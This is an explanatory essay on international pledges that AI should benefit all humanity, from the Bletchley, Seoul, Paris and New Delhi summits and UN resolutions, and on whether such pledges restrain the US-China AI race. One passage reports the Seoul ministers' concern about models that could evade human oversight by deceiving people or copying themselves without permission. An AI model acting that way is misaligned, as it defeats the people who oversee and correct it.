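# Pledges that AI should benefit all of humanity, and the rivalry between the United States and China

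## What is a benefit-for-all pledge, and how could one slow a race?

A benefit-for-all pledge is a statement by one or more governments that artificial intelligence (AI) should serve all people or all countries. Since 2023, governments have made such pledges at international summits on AI and at the United Nations. The United States and China, whose companies build most of the strongest AI systems, have endorsed several. Both have also published plans to lead in AI. A dominance strategy is a national policy whose stated aim is to lead all other countries in AI and to keep that lead.

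A government can make both kinds of statement within weeks. In February 2026 the United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, the closing text of a summit in India, which includes the belief that AI's promise "is best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity" (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). Less than a month later China's legislature passed a five-year plan that pledged "extraordinary measures" to make the country a global leader in AI, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). The White House web page for its *AI Action Plan* opens with the sentence "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence."

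These statements need not contradict each other, because a government may sincerely believe that its own lead is how humanity will benefit. President Trump's executive order of 23 January 2025, quoted in the R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*, combines the two ideas in its aim of "global AI dominance in order to promote human flourishing". Such an aim, whether American or Chinese, would probably do little to reassure readers in the other country.

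Whether the pledges have any effect matters because a race may make AI less safe. In an AI race, each side speeds up or accepts more risk because it fears that the other will get ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race to build AI far beyond human ability would draw resources away from safety research, encourage secrecy, and leave less time for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. If a promise to share AI with everyone could ease the fear between rivals, it would be worth having even if no court could enforce it.

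### Four kinds of text and who has to obey them

A summit declaration is a text that governments negotiate and then endorse at an international meeting. The AI summits have produced non-binding declarations, so the states took on no legal duty and face no penalty for ignoring them. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the New Delhi text as nonbinding and counted 88 countries and organisations that endorsed it, while the Indian ministry lists 92. The governments applied the label "voluntary and non-binding" even to frameworks that the declaration only mentions, such as a charter on spreading access to AI.

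All 193 member states of the United Nations can vote on General Assembly resolutions. The Assembly can bind its members on some internal matters, such as the UN budget, but on a subject like AI it can only make recommendations. A resolution on AI therefore comes from a wider membership than any summit text, but has no more legal force over what a state does with its own technology. A treaty, by contrast, creates legal duties for the states that ratify it.

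National strategies are addressed to a country's own officials. In *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, China's State Council (2017), the country's cabinet, instructed provincial governments and ministries to "carefully implement" the plan, which seeks a "first-mover advantage" for China. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, highlighted its best-known target, to make China the "world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. Officials answer to their superiors for carrying out such a plan, but a foreign government cannot enforce it, and a citizen usually cannot either.

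An executive order is a written instruction from the US president to federal agencies. It needs no vote, and it binds those agencies as far as the Constitution or an act of Congress gives the president authority. It is also easy to undo. The White House's list of AI orders includes one titled "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions", from 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office.

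Most pledges that AI should benefit humanity appear in non-binding documents, while the plans to win the race appear in documents addressed to people who have to act on them. This is a fairly weak reason to be suspicious of the pledges, because governments often neglect their own strategies and sometimes keep promises that no court could enforce.

### What "for all" can mean

A pledge that AI will be "for all humanity" could be a promise about money and access, about power, or about the machines themselves.

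The most familiar reading of the pledge is that AI's gains should be shared. People everywhere would get some of the income, medicines or services that AI makes possible, or at least affordable access to the systems. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the example of states agreeing that if one country's economy exceeded, say, 90% of world output, everyone would receive an equal part of the excess. No AI summit has produced a formula nearly that specific.

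A say in the rules means having a vote on what AI providers may build and when they may switch a service off. A country could receive excellent AI services for free and still have no such vote.

Developers also train an AI to follow certain people's instructions and respect certain values. For a very powerful system, the choice of those people and values might matter more than how the profits are later divided. An AI that obeyed one government could share its products generously, but only for as long as that government wanted it to.

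Government texts usually address the gains. In New Delhi, the states wrote about affordable access, skills, infrastructure and research. They addressed the rules more gently, pairing phrases about international cooperation with respect for national sovereignty. Governments have written very little about aims. The UK government's text of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) refers to "alignment with human intent", but the signatories did not specify which humans' intent.

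### Why including everyone might weaken the urge to win

The argument that a promise of universal benefit could calm a race is older than any of these summits. In outline:

1. Rivals race partly because each fears having to live under an AI that the other built and controls.
2. If any winner's AI served everyone, the loser would lose much less.
3. A rival that has less to lose by coming second will accept less risk in order to come first.
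4. A believable promise that the winner's AI will serve everyone therefore weakens the urge to win at any risk.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes a version of this as the goal programmers should give a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. The AI would act on what humankind as a whole would want if people knew more, thought faster and had "grown up farther together", and only where those wishes agree. One of Yudkowsky's reasons was to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI's starting goal. He imagined terrorists, cautious and clever enough to build such an AI, who ask themselves what advice they would give an American atheist doing the same work. They would like him to follow their scripture, but he would never listen. The best advice he might accept is to include the whole world, and by the same reasoning they ought to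 follow it themselves. Each side would like to control the outcome but can't expect a rival to agree to that, which leaves including everyone.

Yudkowsky acknowledged the limits. He set aside anyone who simply wants to take over the world and anyone too sure of themselves to fear a mistake, then wrote "I honestly don't know" about whether the remaining projects would still have something to fight about.

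Bostrom took up the proposal ten years later and explained why enemies might both accept it. A member of the Taliban and a secular humanist each believe that better-informed people would agree with them, so both can agree to follow humanity's considered wishes. He also saw that the agreement could fail if a selfish nation tried to keep others out of the group whose wishes count. It could also fail if a group fought because it doubted that somebody else's AI would work as promised, even if the builders were sincere about building it for all.

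Bostrom's chapter on strategy applies the reasoning to shared gains, which is closer to what governments have signed. *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading group's summary of that discussion, describes the "race dynamic" in which all sides sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning. Bostrom argued that competitors who expect to lose everything by coming second will take whatever risk is necessary, and that they will invest more in safety when less depends on winning. The winner should also lose little by sharing. If the gains are astronomically large, most people would rather have a guaranteed small part than a chance at the whole.

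In an example with invented numbers, two equally capable governments are racing to build AI. If one is careful, it wins half the time, and the AI is safe whoever wins. If it cuts corners, it wins 80% of the time, but one in five of its victories ends in catastrophe. A safe victory is worth 1 to this government, and a catastrophe is worth 0. If it regards life under the rival's AI as no better than catastrophe, it expects 0.5 from being careful and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 from cutting corners, so it rushes. But if the rival's AI would serve everyone, coming second might be worth 0.8. With the same odds, being careful then yields 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90 and cutting corners yields 0.64 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.80, so the government slows down.

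But a government slows down only if it believes its rival's promise. In this example, if it thinks the rival might break the promise and leave it with nothing, being careful is the better choice only when it believes the promise is more than roughly 58% likely to be honest. A declaration that the rival can sign without giving anything up may not persuade a suspicious government that the promise is that likely to be honest.

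Even if rivals trusted each other's pledges completely, they would have other motives to race. Bostrom conceded that no quantity of resources can satisfy several parties who all want to be at the top of the list, and a dominance strategy by definition seeks rank. Security fears are at least as hard to remove. Military leaders who fear an AI-equipped opponent will not feel safer just because it has offered cheap medical software. If such concerns hold the value of second place down to 0.4, however faithfully the winner shares, haste again beats care in the example above, by 0.72 to 0.70. Companies would also still pursue profit, whatever their governments had endorsed. Miles Brundage, whose comments *Superintelligence 28* includes, noted that arms races can arise from market competition as well as from national security, and doubted that so simple a model fits reality. He added that safety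 and capability may sometimes support each other, which would give firms selfish reasons to be careful.

Racing may be a mistake to begin with. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject the argument that the race to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work) is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They argue that advocates of racing overrate the prize and underrate the dangers, and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race as well. If they are right, a government has grounds to slow down even when it trusts nobody's promises.

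Yudkowsky wanted everyone included in the machine's aims, but governments' pledges have mostly offered a share in its products, which does less for a state that fears being ruled. Bostrom thought that the principle that superintelligence should be developed "only for the benefit of all of humanity" was a good place to start, even if vague, and best adopted early, while nobody knows who will win. He thought it would eventually have to become specific requirements that others could verify.

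### Telling restraint from decoration

The pledges may restrain the rivalry between the United States and China, or they may have no effect on it. Or governments may use them to compete, by winning over third countries, justifying measures against the rival or embarrassing it. Each possibility should produce different evidence.

| Evidence | If the pledges restrain | If they change nothing | If they are a tool |
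|---|---|---|---|
| Stated aims | National plans soften or drop the aim of leading | Plans keep the aim and ignore the pledges | Plans present the national lead as the route to everyone's benefit |
| Spending | Money goes to safety and to poorer countries, at some cost to the lead | Spending follows markets and the rival's budget | Help abroad comes tied to the donor's own chips, models or standards |
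| Restrictions on the rival | Governments ease them or carve out shared uses | They tighten or ease for unrelated reasons | Each side defends its own in the name of humanity and condemns the other's |
| Joint limits | Both accept limits that cost them something | None, or limits with other causes | Each proposes limits that would mainly bind the other |

This evidence varies in quality. Stated aims are the easiest to find and the easiest to fake. Spending is real, but it has many causes. Triolo and Goodrich noted that China's technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before their government set any targets. Restrictions are stronger evidence, because a government that forbids sales to a rival usually hurts its own exporters too. Joint limits would be the best evidence of restraint, if they actually limited something. The AI safety channel that CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set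 up AI safety channel* (2026) reported in September is for talks and does not limit what either side may build. More than one of the possibilities can also be true at once, since one ministry may take a pledge seriously while another uses it as a talking point.

Comparing the rivalry before and after the first pledges cannot settle whether they slowed it. Strategies for dominance came first. China's plan dates from 2017, and the White House list includes a February 2019 order on "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". AI also improved greatly while governments were signing declarations, which alone would have given both countries more reason to compete. If the rivalry grew, it might have grown faster without the pledges. The rivalry may also have helped produce the pledges, since alarm about a race is one of the things that brings governments to a summit. There is also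 no third power of similar weight in AI that made no promises and could serve as a good comparison. Better evidence would come from particular decisions in which officials lifted a restriction, delayed a project or gave away money, to their own side's real disadvantage, and the record shows that a pledge was among their reasons.

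## What did states promise at Bletchley, and what became of the wording?

On 1 November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to a declaration at Bletchley Park in England, the first of the summit pledges. The countries included both China and the United States, which had tightened its rules on selling AI chips to China about two weeks earlier.

The idea of universal benefit occurs four times in the UK government's text of the declaration, twice with the verb "affirm" and twice with the stronger verb "resolve". The states express a belief when they "affirm that, for the good of all," AI should be safe, human-centric, trustworthy and responsible, and when they affirm the need for its opportunities to be used "for good and for all". They resolve to work together towards safe AI that "supports the good of all", and to keep up a global dialogue and safety research so that people everywhere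 can enjoy the benefits. "Resolve" occurs four times in the whole declaration, always with cooperation, research or dialogue as its object. The closest any of these resolutions comes to promising action is the one to identify and understand the risks of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) "and as appropriate act". A government could fulfil all four by sending people to meetings and funding some research.

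The states agreed to build a shared scientific picture of the risks, and each would write its own risk-based policies, which might differ with national circumstances. They used firmer language about developers of unusually powerful systems, declaring that these companies have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. But they only "encourage" transparency about dangerous capabilities, and they qualify it as "context-appropriate".

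Nobody at Bletchley promised to build less AI or to build it more slowly, or named a point at which a developer should stop. No government promised to share models, chips or profits. The states "welcome" policies that "could help" poorer countries strengthen their capacity. The declaration does not use the words "race" or "competition". Its only hint of rivalry is a reference to "the acceleration of investment in technology", which it does not attribute to anyone. The pledge also excluded military AI. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) reproduces a draft of the later Paris text, in which a footnote limits the statement to civil uses "in line with the approach of previous Summits". The summits therefore did not address the security fears that are probably the hardest part of the rivalry to calm.

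The declaration is much more specific about danger. The states wrote that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident, and they singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology. Getting the United States and China to sign the same warning was an achievement, even though it didn't require either of them to act.

The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists "more ambitious policies" that participants discussed and put off to later summits. Several participants suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing. Another idea was to presume a model dangerous until its developer had proved it safe, so that it would have to pass checks before release. The last item on the list is equity, meaning how to make sure that the widest range of people could benefit from AI and be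 shielded from its harms. The states invoked the good of all in the declaration's opening paragraph, but the chair listed how to achieve it among the questions left for later. The summit did produce some funding for this goal, an £80 million programme for responsible AI in Africa announced by Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and other partners.

### China in the building

Britain wanted China at Bletchley, but not in every session. Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, welcomed China's attendance but told reporters that it "might not be appropriate for China to join" sessions for like-minded countries, according to Fortune (2023). China took part on the first day, when the states agreed the declaration. On the second day it was missing from Britain's list of participants, the official handshakes and the group photograph, and Britain declined to say why. China's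 science ministry then announced that its vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, had attended a ministerial meeting that day, The Japan Times (2023) reported.

The second day also produced the summit's most practical agreement, for governments to help test the next generation of models before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the governments behind it as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU. China is not on the list, and none of the ten firms listed is Chinese. China's absence is understandable, since a company showing an unreleased model to government testers would hardly want a rival power's officials in the room. But it meant that the pledge the United States and China both joined was the broad statement about everyone's good, which had less content than the testing agreement.

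### Seoul sharpens the text and loses China

Six months later, the eleven governments in the Bletchley testing group held a leaders' session on 21 May 2024 and issued the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024). The leaders committed themselves to protecting "democratic values", a phrase that does not appear in the Bletchley text and that Beijing would have found awkward. According to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, the hosts invited China only to the next day's meeting of ministers, so Beijing did not have to decide whether to sign.

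The ministers' text is the strongest of the series on both universal benefit and danger. In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), as kept by "The World and Japan" Database, the ministers stated a shared intent to "unlock the benefits of AI for all" and added that those benefits "should be shared equitably". They also went well past Bletchley on danger, describing two kinds of model that could pose severe risks: one that could meaningfully help terrorists or other non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and one that could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies and scientists on thresholds, meaning levels of risk that would count as severe unless developers took precautions.

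The UK government's press release *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this as countries agreeing for the first time to develop shared thresholds. The ministers themselves stated only "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France. They did not say what anyone would do when a model crossed a threshold. Still, they set a task with a deadline, which states had not done at Bletchley.

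Ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative signed the statement. China sent officials, academics and companies, and joined the safety discussions in person, but did not sign. Its reasons are unclear. The statement did not use the phrase "democratic values", so that cannot be the explanation. The references to human rights cannot explain it either, since China had accepted similar ones at Bletchley and would do so again in Paris. The plan for thresholds and for cooperation between national safety institutes was new, and China may have been wary of joining an effort that the Bletchley testing group had started without China. That is a guess, however, and Brazil and Ireland, which had both been at Bletchley, did not sign either.

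### Paris without Washington and London

France hosted the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair, and more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes a deliberate turn from risk to adoption and investment, and reports that President Macron announced over €109 billion in commitments to French AI.

The universal phrase is broader than before in the closing text, the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). The signatories wanted an AI ecosystem "advancing the public interest of all, for all and by all". They launched a platform to support public-interest AI and called for help for developing countries to build their own AI capacity. They also addressed energy use, jobs, gender equality, linguistic diversity and the danger of a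 few companies dominating the market, and reaffirmed plans for a dialogue and a scientific panel on AI at the United Nations.

The signatories still called for "safe" AI and commended the earlier summits for their work on it, so CSIS went a little too far in concluding that safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents. But the signatories no longer described what might go wrong with frontier models. They didn't mention catastrophe, biological weapons or systems escaping human oversight, nor the thresholds for which ministers in Seoul had wanted proposals by this summit. Many companies had by then written the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul, but none presented its framework at the event.

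Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union Commission are on the Canadian list of signatories. China is among them, and the German broadcaster DW (2025) credited France and India with securing China's support. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign.

Vice President JD Vance gave the American view in a speech on the second day, his first abroad in the job. He told the delegates that he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago". The future of AI, he said, was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (*JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*). Bloomberg Government's *Vance Warns Europe Against Over-Regulation of Emerging AI* (2025) quotes him calling the United States "the leader in AI" and saying that the administration "plans to keep it that way". He criticised European rules on online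 content and data protection, and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. Without naming China, he accused authoritarian regimes of stealing AI and using it for surveillance and propaganda, and promised to "block such efforts full stop". He left before Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke.

The speech makes the refusal easy to understand, but it was not an official explanation. The Law Gazette noted that the US declined to give its reasons. In a news report carried by Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, an official from a signatory country who was at the talks said that language about multilateralism had put the Americans off. CSIS heard that they also disliked the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

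These accounts are plausible, but the United States had accepted much of this vocabulary before. "Inclusive" occurs six times in the Bletchley Declaration, which also contains a commitment to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. The French text went further on governance and the environment, but the bigger change was in Washington, where Donald Trump had taken office three weeks earlier. Negotiators rewrote only one sentence between the draft that the Council of the European Union circulated on 7 February and the final version. They replaced a reference to "mapping" AI governance with a milder one to taking note of discussions elsewhere, and struck no last-minute bargain to win Trump over. The Council's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that EU governments had approved the text unanimously on 6 February, and labels the statement an "NBI", or non-binding instrument.

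The British government gave reasons for not signing. In LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025), a spokesman for the prime minister said the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". He denied that Britain was following the Americans, saying "This isn't about the US. This is about our own national interest". Five months later Twycross (2025), a British minister, repeated the explanation almost word for word in answer to a question from a member of the House of Lords. She added that Britain had agreed with much of the statement and had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

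Some doubted the British government's complaint that the declaration lacked detail. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. Someone close to the government had called the wording "too restrictive", in the report that Unique Tokens carried, which is hard to reconcile with a complaint about missing detail. John Tasioulas, a philosopher quoted in the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, saw alignment with the United States combined with an existing British preference for lighter regulation than the EU's. The Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* is more sceptical of the American explanation, calling it an "undeniably convenient narrative" and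 looking for causes in domestic policy. The fact-checking charity Full Fact, in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility*, focused less on the motive than on the damage to Britain's reputation for trustworthy AI.

Some evidence supports the official British explanation. Within days the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which fits its stated concern with security. The next summit would help to test whether that concern was the reason for refusing.

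Vance's defenders thought he had corrected a mistake. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised his rejection of "risk-averse" European regulation, and Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, called the move away from safety "a much-needed paradigm shift". On this view, people are more likely to benefit from AI if governments let companies build it quickly, so refusing to sign the statement did not mean rejecting the goal of universal benefit. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, also opposed signing and urged countries to refuse, but for the opposite reason, because it found the text vague and unambitious. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

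### Everybody signs in New Delhi

A year later, India got China, the United Kingdom and the United States to endorse a joint text again. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) gives the full wording and lists 89 endorsers, comprising 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (a UN agency). Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel are also on the list.

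Other tallies range from 88, which India's state broadcaster reported on 21 February in News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), to the foreign ministry's 92. Late signatories probably account for the difference. The discrepancy doesn't affect the United States or China, though China's enthusiasm is hard to judge from its signature. The summit overlapped with Chinese New Year, and a participant quoted in *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* called the Chinese presence "almost nonexistent" as a result.

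The text opens with a Sanskrit motto about the welfare and happiness of all, and the states recognise the importance of making AI resources more affordable so that "all countries" can develop and use AI. But the words "safety", "risk", "governance" and "human rights" do not appear in it. Instead of the dangers that earlier signatories wrote about, it mentions "potential security aspects" and says that a better understanding of them "remains important". Six times the states "take note" of a charter, network or playbook, which is one of the weakest ways a government can acknowledge a document. The word "voluntary" appears ten times, but never in the Bletchley Declaration, which was just as voluntary.

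The later text omits nearly everything that reportedly bothered the Americans in Paris, including the words "inclusive", "sustainable" and "diversity" and any mention of the United Nations or its planned dialogue on AI. It keeps a general call for international cooperation.

American policy had not changed. Kratsios (2026), the head of the US delegation, began *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* by recalling how Vance had tried to turn the conversation "from safety to opportunity". If the American position was the same in both years and the text was different, then the text had moved closer to the American position. This does not show that India cut those passages to get an American signature, because India had its own reasons to prefer a text about access and economic growth and might have written much the same one without any pressure. The wording was already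 almost final in the draft in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), dated 10 February and marked "revised", so any bargaining over it had happened earlier.

Britain's return is harder to explain by the reasons it gave. It had refused to sign the Paris statement on the grounds that it contained too little about global governance and national security. The text it endorsed in New Delhi covered neither, apart from a few general lines on making AI systems secure. The anonymous complaint that the Paris wording was "too restrictive" fits this sequence much better than the official reason, and so does the theory that Britain preferred to take the same position as the United States. The two signatures alone don't show which of these explanations is right.

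### Did vagueness buy the signatures?

| Summit text | Universal-benefit phrase | Safety content | Signatories | US | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | "for the good of all" | Possible catastrophic harm; shared research on risks | 28 countries, EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul leaders, May 2024 | None; "human well-being" | Safety institutes and joint research | 10 countries, EU | Yes | Yes | Not invited |
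| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | "benefits of AI for all" | Plan for severe-risk thresholds | 27 countries, EU | Yes | Yes | Attended, did not join |
| Paris, February 2025 | "of all, for all and by all" | General support for safe AI; no frontier dangers | 58 countries, EU, African Union Commission | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | "shared by humanity" | None by that name; security and trust | 87 countries, EU, one UN agency | Yes | Yes | Yes |

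The table shows that the number of signatories grew from 29 to 89 as the safety content thinned out, and that the text endorsed by the most governments demands the least. This is weaker evidence for a cynical reading than it first appears, because the guest lists also grew, and a host that invites four times as many governments will usually collect more signatures, whatever the text. Britain invited a small group of countries with relatively advanced AI, and all those attending agreed to the declaration. France and India each welcomed more than 100 countries, some of which did not sign.

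A fairer comparison includes only the 28 countries that were at Bletchley. Of these, 25 joined the ministers' statement in Seoul, the sharpest of the three later texts on safety; 22 signed the milder Paris text; and 26 appear on the embassy's list for the New Delhi text, the weakest. If vagueness about danger attracted governments, more of these countries should have signed in Paris than in Seoul. But the missing countries may have had reasons unrelated to the wording, and the numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion.

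The United States agreed to detailed language about catastrophic risk under one president, then under the next refused to sign the Paris text, which had dropped that language. China accepted the language on catastrophic risk at Bletchley, did not join the ministers' statement in Seoul, and signed again in Paris. Neither government was simply holding out for fewer words about safety. The reported American objections in Paris were to particular commitments on governance and inclusion, and the United States signed again once those were gone. Vaguer wording helped to get its signature, but only because the passages that became vaguer were ones it disliked. The texts also lost the plan for thresholds along the way, and the New Delhi text did not restore it.

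Some promise of benefit for humanity survived every rewrite, and no government is reported to have refused a text because of it, perhaps because the promise never specified an amount, a recipient or a date. The disputes were over words that seemed likely to have practical consequences, such as "governance". The Paris statement was not binding, so the United States could have signed it and then ignored it. By refusing, the administration acted as if signing had some drawback, perhaps because other governments would quote the text back at Washington or because its own supporters would object.

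## What do the United Nations resolutions on AI commit states to?

In 2024 the United States and China each led a resolution on AI through the United Nations General Assembly, and each backed the other's. The Assembly adopted the American one, resolution 78/265, on 21 March and the Chinese one, resolution 78/311, on 1 July. It adopted both without a vote, because no member asked for one. Like all the Assembly's texts on AI, both are only recommendations.

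| | Resolution 78/265, March 2024 | Resolution 78/311, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | United States | China |
| Subject | Safe AI for sustainable development | Capacity-building in AI |
| Co-sponsors | 123 | Over 140 |
| The rival's position | China co-sponsored | The US supported it |
| Universal phrase | "for the benefit of all" | "artificial intelligence for good for all" |
| Beneficiaries singled out | Developing countries, above all the least developed | Developing countries; also women and girls, people with disabilities, Indigenous Peoples, the poor and the rural |
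| Military AI | Excluded | Excluded |

The sponsor counts come from ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. China became a sponsor of the American resolution late and was not among the 55 countries named on the draft of 11 March, which the Assembly adopted as *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024).

Every numbered paragraph of a resolution opens with a verb that shows how much the members are asking of themselves. In the March text, they "resolve" to bridge the digital divides between and within countries and to promote safe, secure and trustworthy AI in aid of the UN's development goals for 2030. They "call upon" one another to help developing countries gain access to AI, through means such as funding, training and better infrastructure. They use one of the weaker verbs, "encourage", when asking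 governments to promote safe AI "for the benefit of all", and add "where appropriate", a condition that each government interprets for itself. That paragraph lists 17 measures, from testing systems before release to labelling AI-generated content.

In March, in the most demanding sentence of either resolution, the members called on all states to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law. Some governments would have to switch systems off to follow this. But the Assembly did not say who decides whether a system complies, so in practice the government using it decides. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), a note published by the American Society of International Law, concludes that the resolution sets goals and principles but creates no rules and starts no process towards a treaty.

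The Chinese-led text, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), is about capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries obtain the skills, data and computing needed to use and build AI. The General Assembly declares in the preamble that states "should enjoy equal opportunities" in designing, developing and using AI, but the preamble does not call for any action. The Assembly later encourages richer countries to offer more training, joint laboratories and technical assistance. The only instruction with a deadline required the UN secretary-general to report on the difficulties of developing countries at the Assembly's eightieth session, which opened in September 2025.

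Both resolutions favour the transfer of technology to poorer countries "on mutually agreed terms", so a company or government that owns the technology can refuse or set its own price. The July text does not mention computing power, although a shortage of it is one of the main obstacles to building AI in poorer countries. The American text mentions "compute resources" once.

Neither resolution covers military AI. In March the members limited the text to systems "in the non-military domain", and in July they wrote that their resolution "does not touch" military development or use. Civilian and military AI are hard to separate in practice, since the same chip or model can often serve both a hospital and an army. A government that wants to withhold technology from a rival can usually find a military reason to do so.

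### Friendly sponsors, same quarrel

On the day the Assembly adopted the Chinese resolution, China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, thanked the United States for its "positive role" and called the two resolutions complementary. He also criticized a rule that the US Treasury had proposed ten days earlier to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. The Chinese resolution calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI, and Fu said China did not think the American measures fostered an inclusive one, ABC News reported.

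The American resolution already contained nearly the same phrase, but in it the members only recognised a need for more collaboration to provide such an environment, whereas in July they called on the international community to provide it. The United States twice accepted wording that China could quote against it, and still went on proposing restrictions. Fu's remarks are a fairly clear case of a government using a pledge against its rival, though they don't show that China sponsored the resolution for that purpose. Most of the text is about training and development aid, and it seems unlikely to have been a complaint about an investment rule that the Treasury announced only on 21 June.

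### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

In September 2024 the Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of principles and commitments on digital technology, as an annex to the Pact for the Future. In the compact, states decided to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting on how to govern it. A UN advisory body had recommended both that month. Spain and Costa Rica then led the negotiations over the details, which the Assembly settled on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

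The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, so the United States and China can have at most two members each, like any other country. The panel's main task is to write an annual report summarising existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The Assembly requires the report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Assembly gave the panel no power to inspect laboratories or demand data from companies.

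The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners that lasts up to two days. Its two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary afterwards. The topics include safety, human rights, open-source models and, this time explicitly, "high-performance computing" in developing countries. Military AI is excluded here too.

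The United States let this resolution pass without a vote, though it was willing to object to another one at the same meeting. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the American delegate demanded a vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it.

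### American objections

Four weeks later the United States took a much harder position. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council on 24 September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to Axios (2025). The next day the United States stayed away from the launch of the Dialogue, although Microsoft and Meta took part, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*. In a 2025 statement to the Assembly's disarmament committee, the United States called efforts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive".

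CSIS traced the American reasons to the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Officials believed that international bodies tend to produce burdensome rules, promote cultural agendas at odds with American values, and give China a way to shape the result. They preferred to set standards by getting other countries to adopt American technology.

The dispute came to a vote on 12 February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's members. The American representative asked for a recorded vote and called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly voted 117 to 2 in favour, with the United States and Paraguay against. Tunisia abstained, as did Ukraine, which supported the panel but objected to the expert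 Russia had nominated. The remaining 72 members did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour alongside China and Russia, Newsday reported. Eight days later, in New Delhi, Kratsios again said that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to the Daily Tribune's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026). The United States nonetheless endorsed the summit's declaration.

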